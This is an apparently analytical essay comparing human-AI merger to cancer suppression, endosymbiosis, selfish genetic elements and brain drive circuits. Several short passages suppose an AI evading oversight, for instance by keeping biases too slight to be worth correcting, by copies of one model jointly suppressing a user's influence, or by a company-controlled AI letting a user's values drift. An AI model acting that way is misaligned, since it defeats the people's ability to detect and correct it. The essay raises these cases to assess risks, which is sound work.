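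Bodies limit cancer by restraining cell division, repairing damaged DNA and making damaged cells self-destruct. A cell usually must get past several of these controls before it becomes cancerous. In *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, Lynch (2025) explains that most adult cancers require five or six mutations, so a species' risk should be roughly proportional to $Dt^6$, where $D$ is its body size and $t$ its lifespan. Doubling body size would then double the risk, while doubling lifespan would multiply it by 64.

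Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long. Taken literally, the formula makes a human more than 700 billion times as prone to cancer as a mouse. A ratio that large is impossible because a risk can't exceed 100 percent, but humans don't even get vastly more cancer than mice. This is called Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto. The usual explanation is that larger, longer-lived species have evolved better cancer suppression.

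Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, challenged the paradox with data from 263 species showing that larger species get more cancer. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that Peto had never said otherwise, and that the puzzle is why the risk rises so much less than the number of cells. The dispute is largely about how to define the paradox, since both sides accept that large animals have evolved better defenses. Butler and colleagues estimate that the Asian elephant gets only as much cancer as expected in an animal a tenth of its size. The underlying data are poor, though. Compton and colleagues cite two studies of malignant tumors in Asian elephants, one reporting a rate of 0.4 percent and the other 14.6 percent.

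Elephants are also the most popular example of how suppression evolves. The gene TP53 makes a protein, p53, that can trigger the death of cells with damaged DNA. Humans have one copy of this gene, while elephants have about 20. Sulak, Fong and colleagues reported in 2016 that the number of copies rose as the elephants' ancestors grew larger. Elephant cells are also more likely than human cells to self-destruct after DNA damage. *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* provides evidence that at least one of the extra copies can kill cells.

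Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, doubts that selection for cancer resistance produced all of the elephant's extra TP53 copies. Of the African elephant's 19 extra copies, 14 could now each make at most an 88-amino-acid fragment of the 390-amino-acid protein. The number of copies fits what random duplication would produce, and Nunney calculates that one or two additional tumor-suppressing genes could have offset the elephant's extra cancer risk. *Uncoupling elephant TP53 and cancer* (2023) suggests that the copies may protect sperm production from heat, because elephants' testicles stay inside the body. One or two of the copies may well help suppress cancer, even if most have no function.

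There is evidence that large animals have other defenses against cancer, despite the doubts about TP53. Elephants repair DNA faster than smaller species, according to *Rapid evolution of genes with anti-cancer functions*. Paniagua and Joyce (2026) describe superior DNA maintenance in bowhead whales in *Insights into a long life without cancer*.

Dog breeds show what may happen when cancer suppression has little time to evolve. Breeders created most European breeds in the last 200 years and made some of them very large. Among these modern breeds, cancer causes about 17 percent of deaths in dogs weighing 10 kilograms and 29 percent in those weighing 50 kilograms. In *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis*, da Silva (2026) found that breeds more than 500 years old live 1.3 years longer than modern ones of the same weight. The older breeds also have smaller litters, which may be a trade-off for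 better cancer suppression. This fits the idea that the defenses of large modern breeds have lagged behind their size, but the explanation is tentative because cancer figures exist for only three ancient breeds.

### Cancers that outlive their hosts

An ordinary tumor can't benefit for long from taking over a body, because it dies when the body does. A few cancers have escaped this limit by spreading between animals. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes such tumors in dogs, Tasmanian devils and several kinds of shellfish. Each lineage began as an animal's own tissue and now evolves as a separate, parasitic population.

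Rainey compares such internally generated lineages with AI, which people also made themselves and may still regard as a subordinate tool after it has become something else. An AI implant whose software also ran on a company's servers would resemble a transmissible cancer in that it could outlast any particular user. That wouldn't make it harmful, but its survival would depend little on protecting that user.

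### Suppression in a human-AI pair

Leigh's argument depends on a majority, and a composite of one person and one AI doesn't have one. It resembles the even contest in Scott and West's model, where sophistication matters, and the AI would presumably be the more sophisticated side. Adding more components would help the person only if their interests were closer to hers than to the AI's. Independent AI systems from several companies might check one another. But if she had a dozen copies of the same model in her head, and the copies shared a goal, she would be in a small minority and the copies would have reason to suppress her influence.

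An unwanted goal in an AI would also be harder to detect than a selfish genetic element. Small RNAs recognize a selfish element by its sequence, but nobody can reliably find an unwanted goal by matching strings of numbers inside an AI. Natural selection can also favor a suppressor without anyone noticing the harm, because animals that lack the suppressor leave fewer offspring. A person working with an AI would have to notice that her decisions were going wrong, or someone else would.

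An AI with foresight could make suppression harder by limiting itself to biases too slight to be worth correcting. Selfish genes can't do this, because selection favors stronger versions even when they will eventually provoke a suppressor. In Scott and West's model, small distortions don't add up because only the strongest active element counts, but an AI's slight biases might add up across thousands of a person's decisions.

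Two hundred years may have been too short for large dogs to evolve better defenses against cancer, and a company could update an AI every few months, far too fast for the brain to evolve a defense. But people can deliberately prepare one in advance, by testing each update before installing it and keeping the previous version in case something goes wrong. The flies in Texas similarly already have suppressors for a driver they don't carry. A company could also learn from harm to one user and protect all the others, while natural selection needs many animals to be harmed. The company would then control much of the suppression, which would protect the user only as far as the company's goals matched hers.

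## The evolutionary record of cells that live inside other cells

Selfish genes and cancers arise within an existing organism. In endosymbiosis, one organism lives inside another's cells, and the two can eventually become a single organism. This is probably the closest thing in nature to the merger that Musk and Altman hope for. The mitochondria that supply most of the energy in human cells descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. Their host was an archaeon, a single-celled organism that resembles a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life. The two lineages have lived together for well over a billion years, and the mitochondrion has lost nearly all its independence.

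### How mitochondria came to depend on the nucleus

A free-living bacterium typically has a few thousand genes. A human mitochondrion has 37, and only 13 of them code for proteins. The mitochondrion uses about 1,100 proteins, so nearly 99 percent of them come from genes in the cell's nucleus. Some single-celled organisms have kept about 100 mitochondrial genes, while the mitochondria of malaria parasites make only three proteins of their own.

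Some of the missing genes disappeared because the host already supplied what they made. Others moved to the nucleus. When a mitochondrion breaks down, a piece of its DNA can end up in one of the cell's chromosomes. A gene on that piece is usually useless there at first, but if it acquires a short extra sequence that works as an address label, channels in the mitochondrion's membranes will pull its protein inside. The cell then has two working copies and can lose the mitochondrial one without harm. Genes rarely move the other way, because a cell can survive the bursting of one mitochondrion among hundreds but not of its only nucleus. The nucleus therefore accumulated genes partly because DNA tends to leak into it from mitochondria, and not because the archaeon was the more capable partner.

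The nucleus also controls how mitochondria multiply. In animals, one nuclear gene codes for the protein that wraps around a mitochondrion and pinches it in two, and another codes for the enzyme that copies mitochondrial DNA. Mitochondria can still trigger a cell's death by leaking a protein called cytochrome c, which causes the cell to destroy itself, but proteins from nuclear genes largely control when the leak happens.

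In 2024 biologists reported an organelle at a much earlier stage, the nitroplast, which converts nitrogen gas into compounds that its host, a marine alga, can use. It descends from a bacterium that has evolved alongside the alga for about 91 million years, according to *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles*. Each alga has one nitroplast, and the two divide in step. The nitroplast has lost the genes for capturing carbon, but its genome is still about 85 times as long as a human mitochondrion's. *Living together*, a 2026 review, notes that it imports many proteins made from genes in the alga's nucleus, one of the main reasons to count it as an organelle. The nitroplast seems to be the more dependent partner. Algae given nitrogen compounds can lose their nitroplasts, but nobody has managed to grow a nitroplast outside its host.

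### Cooperation or exploitation by the host

Biologists disagree about whether such partnerships are cooperation or a kind of farming. Researchers can best test this in partnerships whose members they can separate. *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled pond organism, carries several hundred green algae. The algae use light to make sugar, much of which goes to the host, and the host gives them nitrogen in return.

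*The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments that grew *Paramecium* and the algae that live inside it together and apart. *Paramecium* grew faster with algae than without them in bright light, but slower with them in the dark. The algae grew faster alone at every light level. The host also adjusted how many algae it carried, keeping the most in dim light and fewer in the dark or in bright light. In a mathematical model, this pattern gets the host the most carbon for each unit of nitrogen it gives up, and the algae inside the host seemed to be short of nitrogen.

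The host keeps each alga in its own compartment, which lets it control what goes in and out. *The closed nutrient recycling system in the Paramecium-Chlorella photosymbiosis* (2025) reports that *Paramecium* also continuously digests some of its algae, even when it has other food and the algae are supplying sugar, and digests more of them when it is starved or in the dark. *Taming the perils of photosynthesis by eukaryotes* notes that biologists have found no transfer of genes from alga to host in partnerships of this kind, and no import of host proteins into the alga. *Paramecium* can apparently control its algae just by regulating their supplies and numbers.

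Corals seem to take even more from their algae. Sørensen and colleagues report that algae living in corals give up about 95 percent of the sugar they make and take 70 to 100 days to double in number, compared with three days when living free.

The main objection to calling this exploitation is that free-living algae face fewer dangers in a flask than in a pond, where they encounter viruses, strong sunlight and hungry *Paramecium*. In a model by Richard Law and Ulf Dieckmann, free-living victims have to spend resources on avoiding capture. If this uses enough of their resources, a captured victim may reproduce faster than a free one. Both sides then gain if the host's offspring inherit the victims, although the victims would have done best in a world without the host. Whether the relationship counts as cooperation therefore depends on which alternative it is compared with.

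The same choice of what to compare against might arise for people if most of their competitors had merged with AI. Someone who also merged could be better off than someone who refused, but worse off than if nobody had merged. Her consent would be rational, but poor evidence that the arrangement served her goals.

The algae have some defense. *Mutualism on the edge* (Jenkins, 2024) discusses evidence that digesting many algae at once harms the host by releasing fragments of algal RNA that interfere with the host's own genes. The host can also come to need its algae. *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis* reports that when the algae were removed from several strains of *Paramecium*, one strain died out. Dependence is therefore a poor guide to control, because *Paramecium* of that strain couldn't live without their algae but presumably went on rationing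 and eating them for as long as they had them.

In other partnerships, the guest seems to have started as the exploiter. Sørensen and colleagues cite a reconstruction of the ancestry of 42 bacteria that now benefit their hosts. According to that reconstruction, 32 began as parasites and nine as mutual partners, with one case unclear.

### Shared fate and its limits

*Shared fate* is the condition in which components can survive or reproduce only together. Inheritance brings partners close to shared fate, because a bacterium that only passes from parent to offspring can't gain by ruining its host's chances of reproducing. Suppose an infected animal normally leaves two offspring, and both inherit its bacteria. A new strain multiplies so fast that the animal leaves only one, but it also infects three strangers. It occupies four new hosts instead of two, so it spreads. If it couldn't infect strangers,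 it would occupy only one new host and die out.

Screening, like shared fate, can keep a partner useful. Each generation of bobtail squid takes in its luminous bacteria from seawater and screens them in several stages. Sørensen and colleagues conclude that inheritance and similar conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable partnership. A person who could easily test and replace her AI might therefore be safer than one bound to it for life.

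Mitochondria show that considerable conflict can persist even between partners that can't live apart. In most animals and plants, offspring get their mitochondria only from the mother. This prevents the two parents' mitochondria from competing inside the same offspring, but it also means that mitochondria in males leave no descendants.

Most flowering plants produce both seeds and pollen. A mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from making pollen loses nothing, and it gains if the plant puts the saved resources into seeds. Suppose an average plant is the mother of 100 seeds and the father of another 100, while a plant without pollen is the mother of 130 and the father of none. Its mitochondria reach 130 seeds instead of 100. A typical nuclear gene reaches half of all the seeds a plant is the mother or father of, so its total falls from 100 to 65. The nuclear gene would benefit only if the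 plant's own seeds more than doubled.

Such mitochondrial genes exist in many plants. As the parliament of genes would predict, nuclear genes called restorers have evolved to counter them. Many restorers make a protein that enters the mitochondrion through the usual import channels and disables the RNA messages from the sterility gene. The nucleus can do this because it already supplies most of the mitochondrion's parts. But suppression often lags or fails. In some populations of wild thyme, more than half of the plants make no pollen. A few dozen mitochondrial genes can therefore override tens of thousands of nuclear genes, at least on pollen production, where their interests conflict most.

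*Wolbachia*, a group of bacteria that live in the cells of a large share of insect species, go further. They too pass from mothers to offspring through eggs. Depending on the strain and the host, they kill male embryos, turn genetic males into females, or cause females to reproduce without mating. Many strains instead alter the sperm of infected males so that an embryo dies unless its mother carries the same strain. Uninfected females therefore leave fewer offspring, so *Wolbachia* can spread without benefiting the host. Hosts sometimes evolve defenses against these effects very quickly. In Samoa, a strain that killed male butterflies had left about 100 females for every male. After a suppressor spread through the population, the sex ratio became roughly equal in fewer than ten generations.

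Shared fate aligns partners' interests only on what both need to persist. *Wolbachia* in a female need her to survive and lay eggs, but don't need her to have sons. An AI that depended on its user's subscription would likewise have no stake in the user's freedom to cancel.

### Starting an endosymbiosis in the laboratory

Mitochondria provide little evidence of how their partnership with host cells began. In *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*, Giger, Ernst and colleagues (2024) started a new partnership by injecting bacteria into a fungus, *Rhizopus microsporus*, with an extremely fine needle. The injected *E. coli* multiplied quickly, and the fungus walled them off. *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica*, which lives naturally in other strains of the fungus, spread without triggering this defense and got into a few of the spores.

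The researchers then used a cell-sorting machine to pick out the spores that contained bacteria, grew new fungus from them, and repeated this for ten rounds. At first, 6.3 percent of the spores with bacteria germinated, compared with 63 percent of those without. By the tenth round, 75 percent of the spores with bacteria germinated. The proportion of spores containing bacteria rose from 0.01 percent to as much as 24 percent.

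Nearly all the adaptation seems to have occurred in the host. Giger and colleagues found new mutations in the fungus but none in the bacteria, although their method could have missed some large changes. When they put the original bacteria into the evolved fungus, 88 percent of the resulting spores germinated, compared with 39 percent for the original pair. The partnership remained fragile, and spores with bacteria nearly disappeared within five rounds once the researchers stopped selecting for them.

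Gassler, Giger and colleagues (2025), in *Induced endosymbiosis between a fungus and bacterium*, put a bacterium that normally lives on its own inside a fungus. It multiplied there about as fast as it did outside. After 20 rounds of selection, the fungus had come to tolerate the bacteria. More of the infected spores germinated than at the start, and many of the fungus's defense genes were less active. But germinating spores contained about twice as many bacteria as in the second round, and the fungus took 112 minutes to double in size, compared with 98 without bacteria.

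It did so because the researchers discarded every spore without bacteria. By the intervention test, their goals mattered most, since they could have got fungus without bacteria within a few rounds by changing the sorting rule. An employer who hired only people with a particular AI implant could have a similar influence over human-AI pairs without directly controlling the human or the AI.

In fungal strains that naturally carry *M. rhizoxinica*, the bacterium has acquired a control point over its host. Giger and colleagues describe these strains as unable to form spores without it. This ties the fungus's reproduction to the bacterium's presence, which helps the bacterium stay in its host. The dependence may be weaker than it seemed, however. *Light restores sporulation in Rhizopus microsporus cured of its endosymbionts* (2026) reports that fungi without their bacteria can form spores again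 if they get light.

### Proposals that humans and AI could become one organism

Biologists call it a *major transition in individuality* when entities that once reproduced separately form a new kind of organism. Cells joined to form animals, for example, and an archaeon and a bacterium joined to form the complex cell. A transition is "fraternal" if the partners are relatives and "egalitarian" if they are not. An egalitarian transition can still leave one partner with little power, as happened to the bacterium that became the mitochondrion.

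Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that people and AI could begin an egalitarian transition soon. For natural selection to act on human-AI pairs as units, the pairs must differ, reproduce, and pass on their differences. People already meet these conditions, but AI devices don't. Rainey thinks a simple law could make up for this by requiring everyone to carry an AI device and each child to receive one loaded with the algorithms its parents' use had shaped. Pairs would then have descendants that resembled them, and selection would favor pairs that worked well together. He expects the partners to become so dependent on each other that the law would no longer be needed.

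Rainey calls such an outside rule a scaffold, and he illustrates it with an experiment on bacteria. Sixty small wells each held a mixture of red and green bacteria. Every two days, the experimenters chose 30 of the mixtures and used each to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the green bacteria, which grew faster, had completely taken over by the 35th cycle. When they chose the mixtures closest to yellow, the color of an equal mix, both kinds persisted. Selecting among whole mixtures thus overrode the green bacteria's growth advantage. But the experimenters set the goal, and neither kind of bacteria gained any influence over it. Rainey worries that governments or religious groups could similarly slip algorithms that serve their own ends into whatever children inherit.

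He also considers the objection that people have always depended on tools, such as hammers, and passed their designs on. He answers that AI learns from its user and responds in real time, so the two could adapt to each other much faster. This seems right, but it supports a claim about how quickly dependence could develop, not about who would be in charge.

Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg took the idea further in 2025. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces the opening of their paper, which imagines a global AI that doesn't reproduce but persists, learns from people and shapes them in turn. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), humans might supply reproduction and energy in such a system while the AI served as its information hub. Hochberg doesn't find this necessarily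 threatening, since many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and produced more complex and stable organisms. But someone deciding whether to merge presumably cares what happens to her own autonomy, so this history may reassure her less than it would a biologist.

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey sets out three routes:

- **Persistent AI.** A system that people keep retraining and updating influences which humans do well, but has no offspring. Today's language models roughly fit this description. Rainey thinks it could push selection toward acting on humans and AI together, but would fall short of a full transition, because the human-AI composite itself wouldn't reproduce.
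- **Reproducing AI.** AI systems form evolving lineages of their own and enter partnerships with people, much as free-living bacteria did with their hosts. Their interests might diverge from people's, so the partnership would need some form of policing.
- **Inherited AI.** Children receive AI systems that reflect their parents' use, as in the 2023 proposal. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for the kind of transition he has in mind, in which a lineage produces the new component itself.

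The paper also suggests that businesses could become the reproducing units. Companies compete, but they rarely produce new companies that closely resemble them. If a company's routines and knowledge were stored in AI software, the software could copy them into a new company and hire people to fill the gaps. Those people would tend to keep their jobs to the extent that they followed the AI's routines. *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, a short abstract by Schönfeldt, develops this idea and argues that such a transition could happen unintentionally, though the analysis is preliminary. The business version is perhaps the most troubling, because companies can multiply much faster than families.

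Rainey warns that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that starts a transition will end up in control. The archaeon and the bacterium both helped form the complex cell, but the archaeon gave rise to its control center, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, an "energetic workhorse". Humans made AI, but they could still end up in the mitochondrion's position.

### How well the comparison holds

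Few replies have been published. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) accepts the evolutionary framework but argues that it leaves open whether a human and an AI would form a single mind, or where control would lie. Shi describes five levels of integration, from using a tool to sharing one system of memories and representations, and considers the last "not established". Researchers would need to show, among other things, that a person's memories update the AI's records, that those records reorganize what she later remembers, and that she can still correct errors. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey is clarifying how a transition could be recognized, not predicting one.

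Reproducing as a unit and being governed by one part's goals can each occur without the other. A childless man might let an AI make every decision in his life without any evolutionary transition taking place. A family might pass down a perfectly obedient AI for many generations, forming a reproducing composite still governed by human goals. Rainey's conditions are about heredity, so meeting them wouldn't determine whose goals governed.

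Present AI systems come nowhere near meeting these conditions. A company trains a model and supplies it to millions of unrelated people, and children don't inherit a version shaped by their parents' use. The model is more like an infection that spreads between strangers than like a mitochondrion, so shared fate gives little reason to expect its interests to match its user's. Its developers might still align it by design, which evolution can't do.

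Time is another problem. If each child inherited one parent's AI, and one version gave its users 10 percent more children, that version would take about 48 generations to spread from 1 percent of families to half, or some 1,200 years at 25 years per generation. Updates would have changed the AI beyond recognition long before then. But the AI could adapt to people quickly, the reverse of the fungus experiment, in which the host adapted.

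The fate of mitochondria is also weak evidence about capability. Nobody knows which partner was more capable, or even what that would mean for two microbes. The bacterium probably brought the better way of extracting energy, yet it became the subordinate part. Which partner was inside the other seems to have mattered more. Biologists recognize four independent origins of organelles from free-living bacteria, including the nitroplast, and in each case the inner partner gave up control to the outer one. These cases are limited evidence that position matters, though, because importing the host's proteins is part of what makes something an organelle, and a guest that took over its host would be called a parasite instead.

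Being inside matters in a cell because the host controls the guest's supplies and multiplication. With an implanted AI, the company, not the person, would control updates and copying. The company therefore most resembles the nucleus, even though a literal reading of the pattern would favor the person, whose body contains the implant.

The way mitochondrial genes moved to the nucleus suggests how a person could lose independence without a struggle. If her AI remembered names for her, she might forget them and never relearn them. Each such loss would be harmless as long as the AI worked. But unlike a mitochondrion, she could notice what was happening and keep practicing.

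The transferred genes also complicate the claim that the bacterium lost, because they survive in the nucleus and help run the cell. A person's values might likewise survive in an AI that had learned them, and keep governing the composite after her brain had stopped contributing much. But moving a gene changes what helps it spread. A plant's mitochondrial genes spread only through seeds, and one that moves to the nucleus can spread through pollen too. Values stored in an AI would be exposed to retraining and to commercial pressures that never acted on the person's brain, and after enough updates they might no longer be hers.

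## Brain research on simple drives that steer a powerful cortex

The human brain is a more encouraging precedent than the mitochondrion for people who favor merging with AI. Hunger, fear and lust are crude drives, yet much of people's more sophisticated thinking seems to serve them. If a simple part of the brain can govern a more capable one, perhaps a person could govern an AI in the same way.

Musk has argued for years that the limbic system controls the cortex. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk* (2019), he compared the brain to a monkey brain with a computer stuck on it and said "the dumb thing controls the smart thing". The monkey brain is the limbic system, which produces impulses, and the computer is the cortex, which works out how to satisfy them. His favorite example is sex. People put an enormous amount of thought into having it even when they don't want children, and Musk says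 they do this because it makes the limbic system happy.

In a 2024 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Elon Musk described phones and computers as a third layer on top of the limbic system and the cortex. Dating apps, for example, already devote a lot of computing power to serving the sex drive. When Fridman asked what use a superintelligence would have for humans, Musk suggested that they might be a source of will, and that a benign AI might be trying to make the human limbic system happy.

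Neuroscience supports a version of Musk's claim that the cortex serves simple drives. Whether an AI would serve people in the same way depends on why the cortex serves those drives.

### Two parts that evolved together

Musk's picture resembles the "triune brain", a theory Paul MacLean developed in the 1960s. MacLean thought evolution had added a limbic system to a reptilian brain, and later a neocortex. According to Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain*, he also believed the three remained semi-independent, each with its own intelligence and memory. But the basal ganglia, which he assigned to the reptilian brain, already existed in the earliest jawed fish. In *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020) criticize psychology textbooks for still teaching the layered picture long after neurobiologists discredited it.

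The earliest vertebrates already had simple forms of both the cortex and the brain regions that produce basic drives, and the two have evolved together for about half a billion years. This weakens Musk's use of the brain as a precedent for merging with AI, because the cortex did not join an older brain and come under its control.

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, divides the brain in a better way in *Two Subsystems*, part of his series on brain-like AI. He separates the parts that learn from scratch from the parts that don't. The *learning subsystem* makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are close to random at first and become useful through experience. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of circuits that the genes specify. Musk's limbic system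 includes parts of both subsystems, since the term normally covers the hypothalamus as well as the amygdala and hippocampus.

The steering subsystem controls some behavior directly. For example, a circuit in the mouse brainstem makes the animal run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. For this report's question, though, the steering subsystem's most important job is to send the signals that train the learning subsystem. Human and squirrel cortices learn in broadly similar ways, but a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts while a human's rewards gaining status, so the two animals come to want very different things.

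Byrnes also explains that the steering subsystem needs its own senses. The visual cortex learns to recognize birds, but the genes can't specify in advance which neurons will do so, so they can't wire those neurons to the circuit for running away. A separate region, the superior colliculus, gives the steering subsystem a rougher view of the world. This means the drives don't depend on the cortex for everything they respond to, which gives them an advantage over the ignorant principals in economic models.

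### How fixed circuits can reward learned ideas

Adam Marblestone, writing in the magazine Asterisk, illustrates a puzzle for this theory with the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The bad feeling presumably comes in large part from the steering subsystem, but no innate circuit can represent "scientist", let alone "scientist I admire". Byrnes's solution is a set of learned circuits that he calls *thought assessors*. A simple case is a girl who tries a new kind of cake:

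1. Signals from her tongue go to the cortex and, by a separate route, to the brainstem. Fixed circuits in the brainstem respond to the sugar and fat by making her salivate and sending out a reward signal.
2. One thought assessor does nothing but predict that reward signal. It takes input from many neurons in the cortex, and some of these are active because she is thinking about the cake. The assessor predicted a small reward and a large one arrived, so its connections from the active neurons get stronger.
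3. A week later she thinks of the cake again. The same neurons become active, and the assessor predicts a reward although she has nothing in her mouth. Fixed circuits can use this prediction because it is a forecast of one of their own signals. They don't need to represent cake.
4. If nothing contradicts the forecast, the steering subsystem turns it into an actual reward signal. The thought of cake persists, and thoughts that lead toward cake, such as a plan to visit the bakery, become attractive too.

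A simple learning rule shows how the second step could work. If $p$ is the predicted reward and $r$ the actual one, each slice changes the prediction by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error:

$$p \leftarrow p + \alpha\,(r-p)$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$ and a reward of 1, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.83 after five slices. If the bakery then ruined the recipe and the reward fell to 0, five more slices would bring the prediction down to 0.14, so the cake would lose most of its appeal without continued reward from the brainstem.

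Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of assessors, each predicting a different signal, such as goosebumps or crying. In one of his best-developed examples, a baby laughs when it is basically safe despite mild signs of danger, as when someone tickles it. An assessor that learned to predict laughter could gradually come to respond to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, until the person, as an adult, laughed at a joke.

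In the fourth step, the steering subsystem resembles Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, who approves proposals she can't judge. The learning subsystem's forecast largely determines whether the thought of cake persists. The drives stay in charge because they can override that forecast when they have information of their own. In a 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, rats learned that a lever signaled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they turned away from it. When the researchers then made the rats crave salt, the rats approached the lever at once, before tasting the water in their new state.

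Errors also change a thought assessor's connections to make its next forecast more accurate, and nothing rewards it for making the cake seem better than it is. An AI that told a person how much she would enjoy things would play a similar role, but the company that trained it might well profit from a wrong forecast.

### Hunger neurons and the learning signal

The best evidence that a small innate part can steer the whole comes from AgRP neurons, hypothalamic cells that become active when an animal is short of food. The sight or smell of food silences them within seconds, before the animal has taken a bite, so it was unclear how they drive eating. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, made these neurons sensitive to light in mice. They stimulated the neurons for an hour in well-fed mice with no food present, then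 switched off the light and provided food. The mice ate nearly as much as they did after a night without food. Even one minute of stimulation raised their intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and delaying the food by 30 minutes only slightly weakened the effect of longer stimulation.

The mice also worked for food. After an hour of stimulation, they pressed a lever an average of 223 times when it delivered pellets, compared with 28 times for a lever that did nothing. This is hard to explain as a chewing reflex, since the hunger signal led the mice to use a skill they had learned.

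Stimulation also changed what the mice wanted later. Chen and colleagues offered them strawberry and orange gels with no calories, then repeatedly gave them the less popular flavor after stimulating the hunger neurons. The mice came to prefer it. In another test, a single session of stimulation made mice overeat an unfamiliar kind of pellet on later days without stimulation. A night of free access to the pellets removed the effect. By the intervention test, the hunger neurons govern feeding in the moment and can also shape the preferences that govern it later. In the gel experiment, the researchers controlled the neurons, so they decided which flavor the mice came to prefer.

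Some dopamine neurons respond to how much better things turn out than expected, which makes them a plausible source of training signals. Recent studies have begun to show how hunger affects these signals. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025), researchers used a drug to activate the hunger neurons of five fed mice. The share of food trials that the mice performed correctly rose from 22 to 65 percent, and their dopamine neurons responded more strongly to food cues. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, found that hunger neurons affect dopamine release indirectly. They reduce the inhibition of dopamine neurons, which amplifies the response to food, while the response to other rewards weakens. A drive can thus change what counts as a reward without specifying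 any particular action.

Still, not every brain needs these neurons. According to *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* (2017), adult mice starve if researchers destroy the neurons, but mice that lose them soon after birth eat almost normally. Young brains can apparently develop another way to control feeding. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* (2025) reports that the results in adults are also mixed. The steering subsystem may owe some of its control over behavior to having many overlapping circuits, so that losing one rarely ends a drive.

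### Cell types and damaged brains

Two 2023 atlases of the mouse brain add evidence from cell types. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* sorted about four million cells into 5,322 clusters and found more types of neurons in the lower part of the brain than in the upper part, which includes the cortex. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* found a remarkably high diversity of cell types in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus. Marblestone argues that this is expected if evolution stored its detailed instructions in the steering subsystem and left the cortex a fairly uniform learning machine.

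The atlases fit the theory, but they also fit a simpler explanation. The brainstem and hypothalamus control breathing, temperature and much else, and these jobs might require many cell types even if none of them trained the cortex. Still, the diversity of cell types suggests that "the dumb thing" is a poor description of the steering subsystem, which can't reason about cake or careers but seems to contain a great deal of inherited information about what animals need.

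People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, can know that a choice is bad and still make it, possibly because their knowledge is no longer linked to feeling. In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) had ten healthy people and six patients with such damage draw cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but had large penalties, for an average net loss of $250 over ten cards. The other two paid $50 a card and had smaller penalties, for an average net gain of $250. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, and started avoiding the bad decks before they could explain why. The patients did not sweat before reaching for a bad deck. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

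Fellows and Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer began with a run of wins, and patients with similar damage then played normally. The original patients may therefore have had trouble unlearning a good first impression, which wouldn't mean that reason is helpless without the drives. The damaged region is also part of the cortex, so the original study shows at most that choices depend on a connection between knowledge and value, not that the value comes from the hypothalamus.

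### Which parts of the theory are untested

Innate drives clearly influence learning, but the idea of thought assessors is much more speculative. Research on songbirds offers some support. A young bird's dopamine neurons respond to how closely its notes match a song it memorized from an older bird, and those signals fade when it sings to a potential mate, so a reward can depend on a learned memory and on the social situation. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, each sending signals to its own part of the fly's learning center, as one would expect if the brain trained many assessors separately.

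Neither case shows that the human brain has thought assessors like those Byrnes describes. Byrnes places them mainly in the striatum and nearby regions, but Marblestone considers the theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. The biggest gap concerns social instincts. Researchers have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that contribute to loneliness and mating, but nobody has traced the route from such a circuit to something like a person's wish for justice.

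### Why an AI might not serve people as the cortex serves the drives

If Byrnes is right, the cortex serves the drives because they trained it. On his account, it began without goals and acquired all of them by learning from the drives' signals. He compares a cortex without those signals to a game-playing program whose reward is always zero, which would make random moves forever. A company would have trained an AI implant before the person received it, so the person's drives would have had no part in forming any goals it already had.

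niplav calls Musk's comparison "leaky" for a related reason. The limbic system, niplav writes, is not best modeled as a more intelligent optimizer than the cortex with different goals. This wording is slightly off target, since Musk puts the AI above the cortex and never claims that the limbic system is the more intelligent part. But the objection also applies to the cortex, which is more intelligent than the drives but doesn't seem to be a separate optimizer with rival goals. Byrnes likewise rejects the idea that his two subsystems are competing agents. If so, the brain shows that a simple part can direct a powerful one that has no independent agenda. It is no evidence about a powerful part that has one.

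The cortex and hypothalamus also share one body and one set of genes, and they can't separate. The cortex can't rewire the hypothalamus just by thinking about it, but an AI that could write to the brain might alter the drives, as some medical implants already alter motivation.

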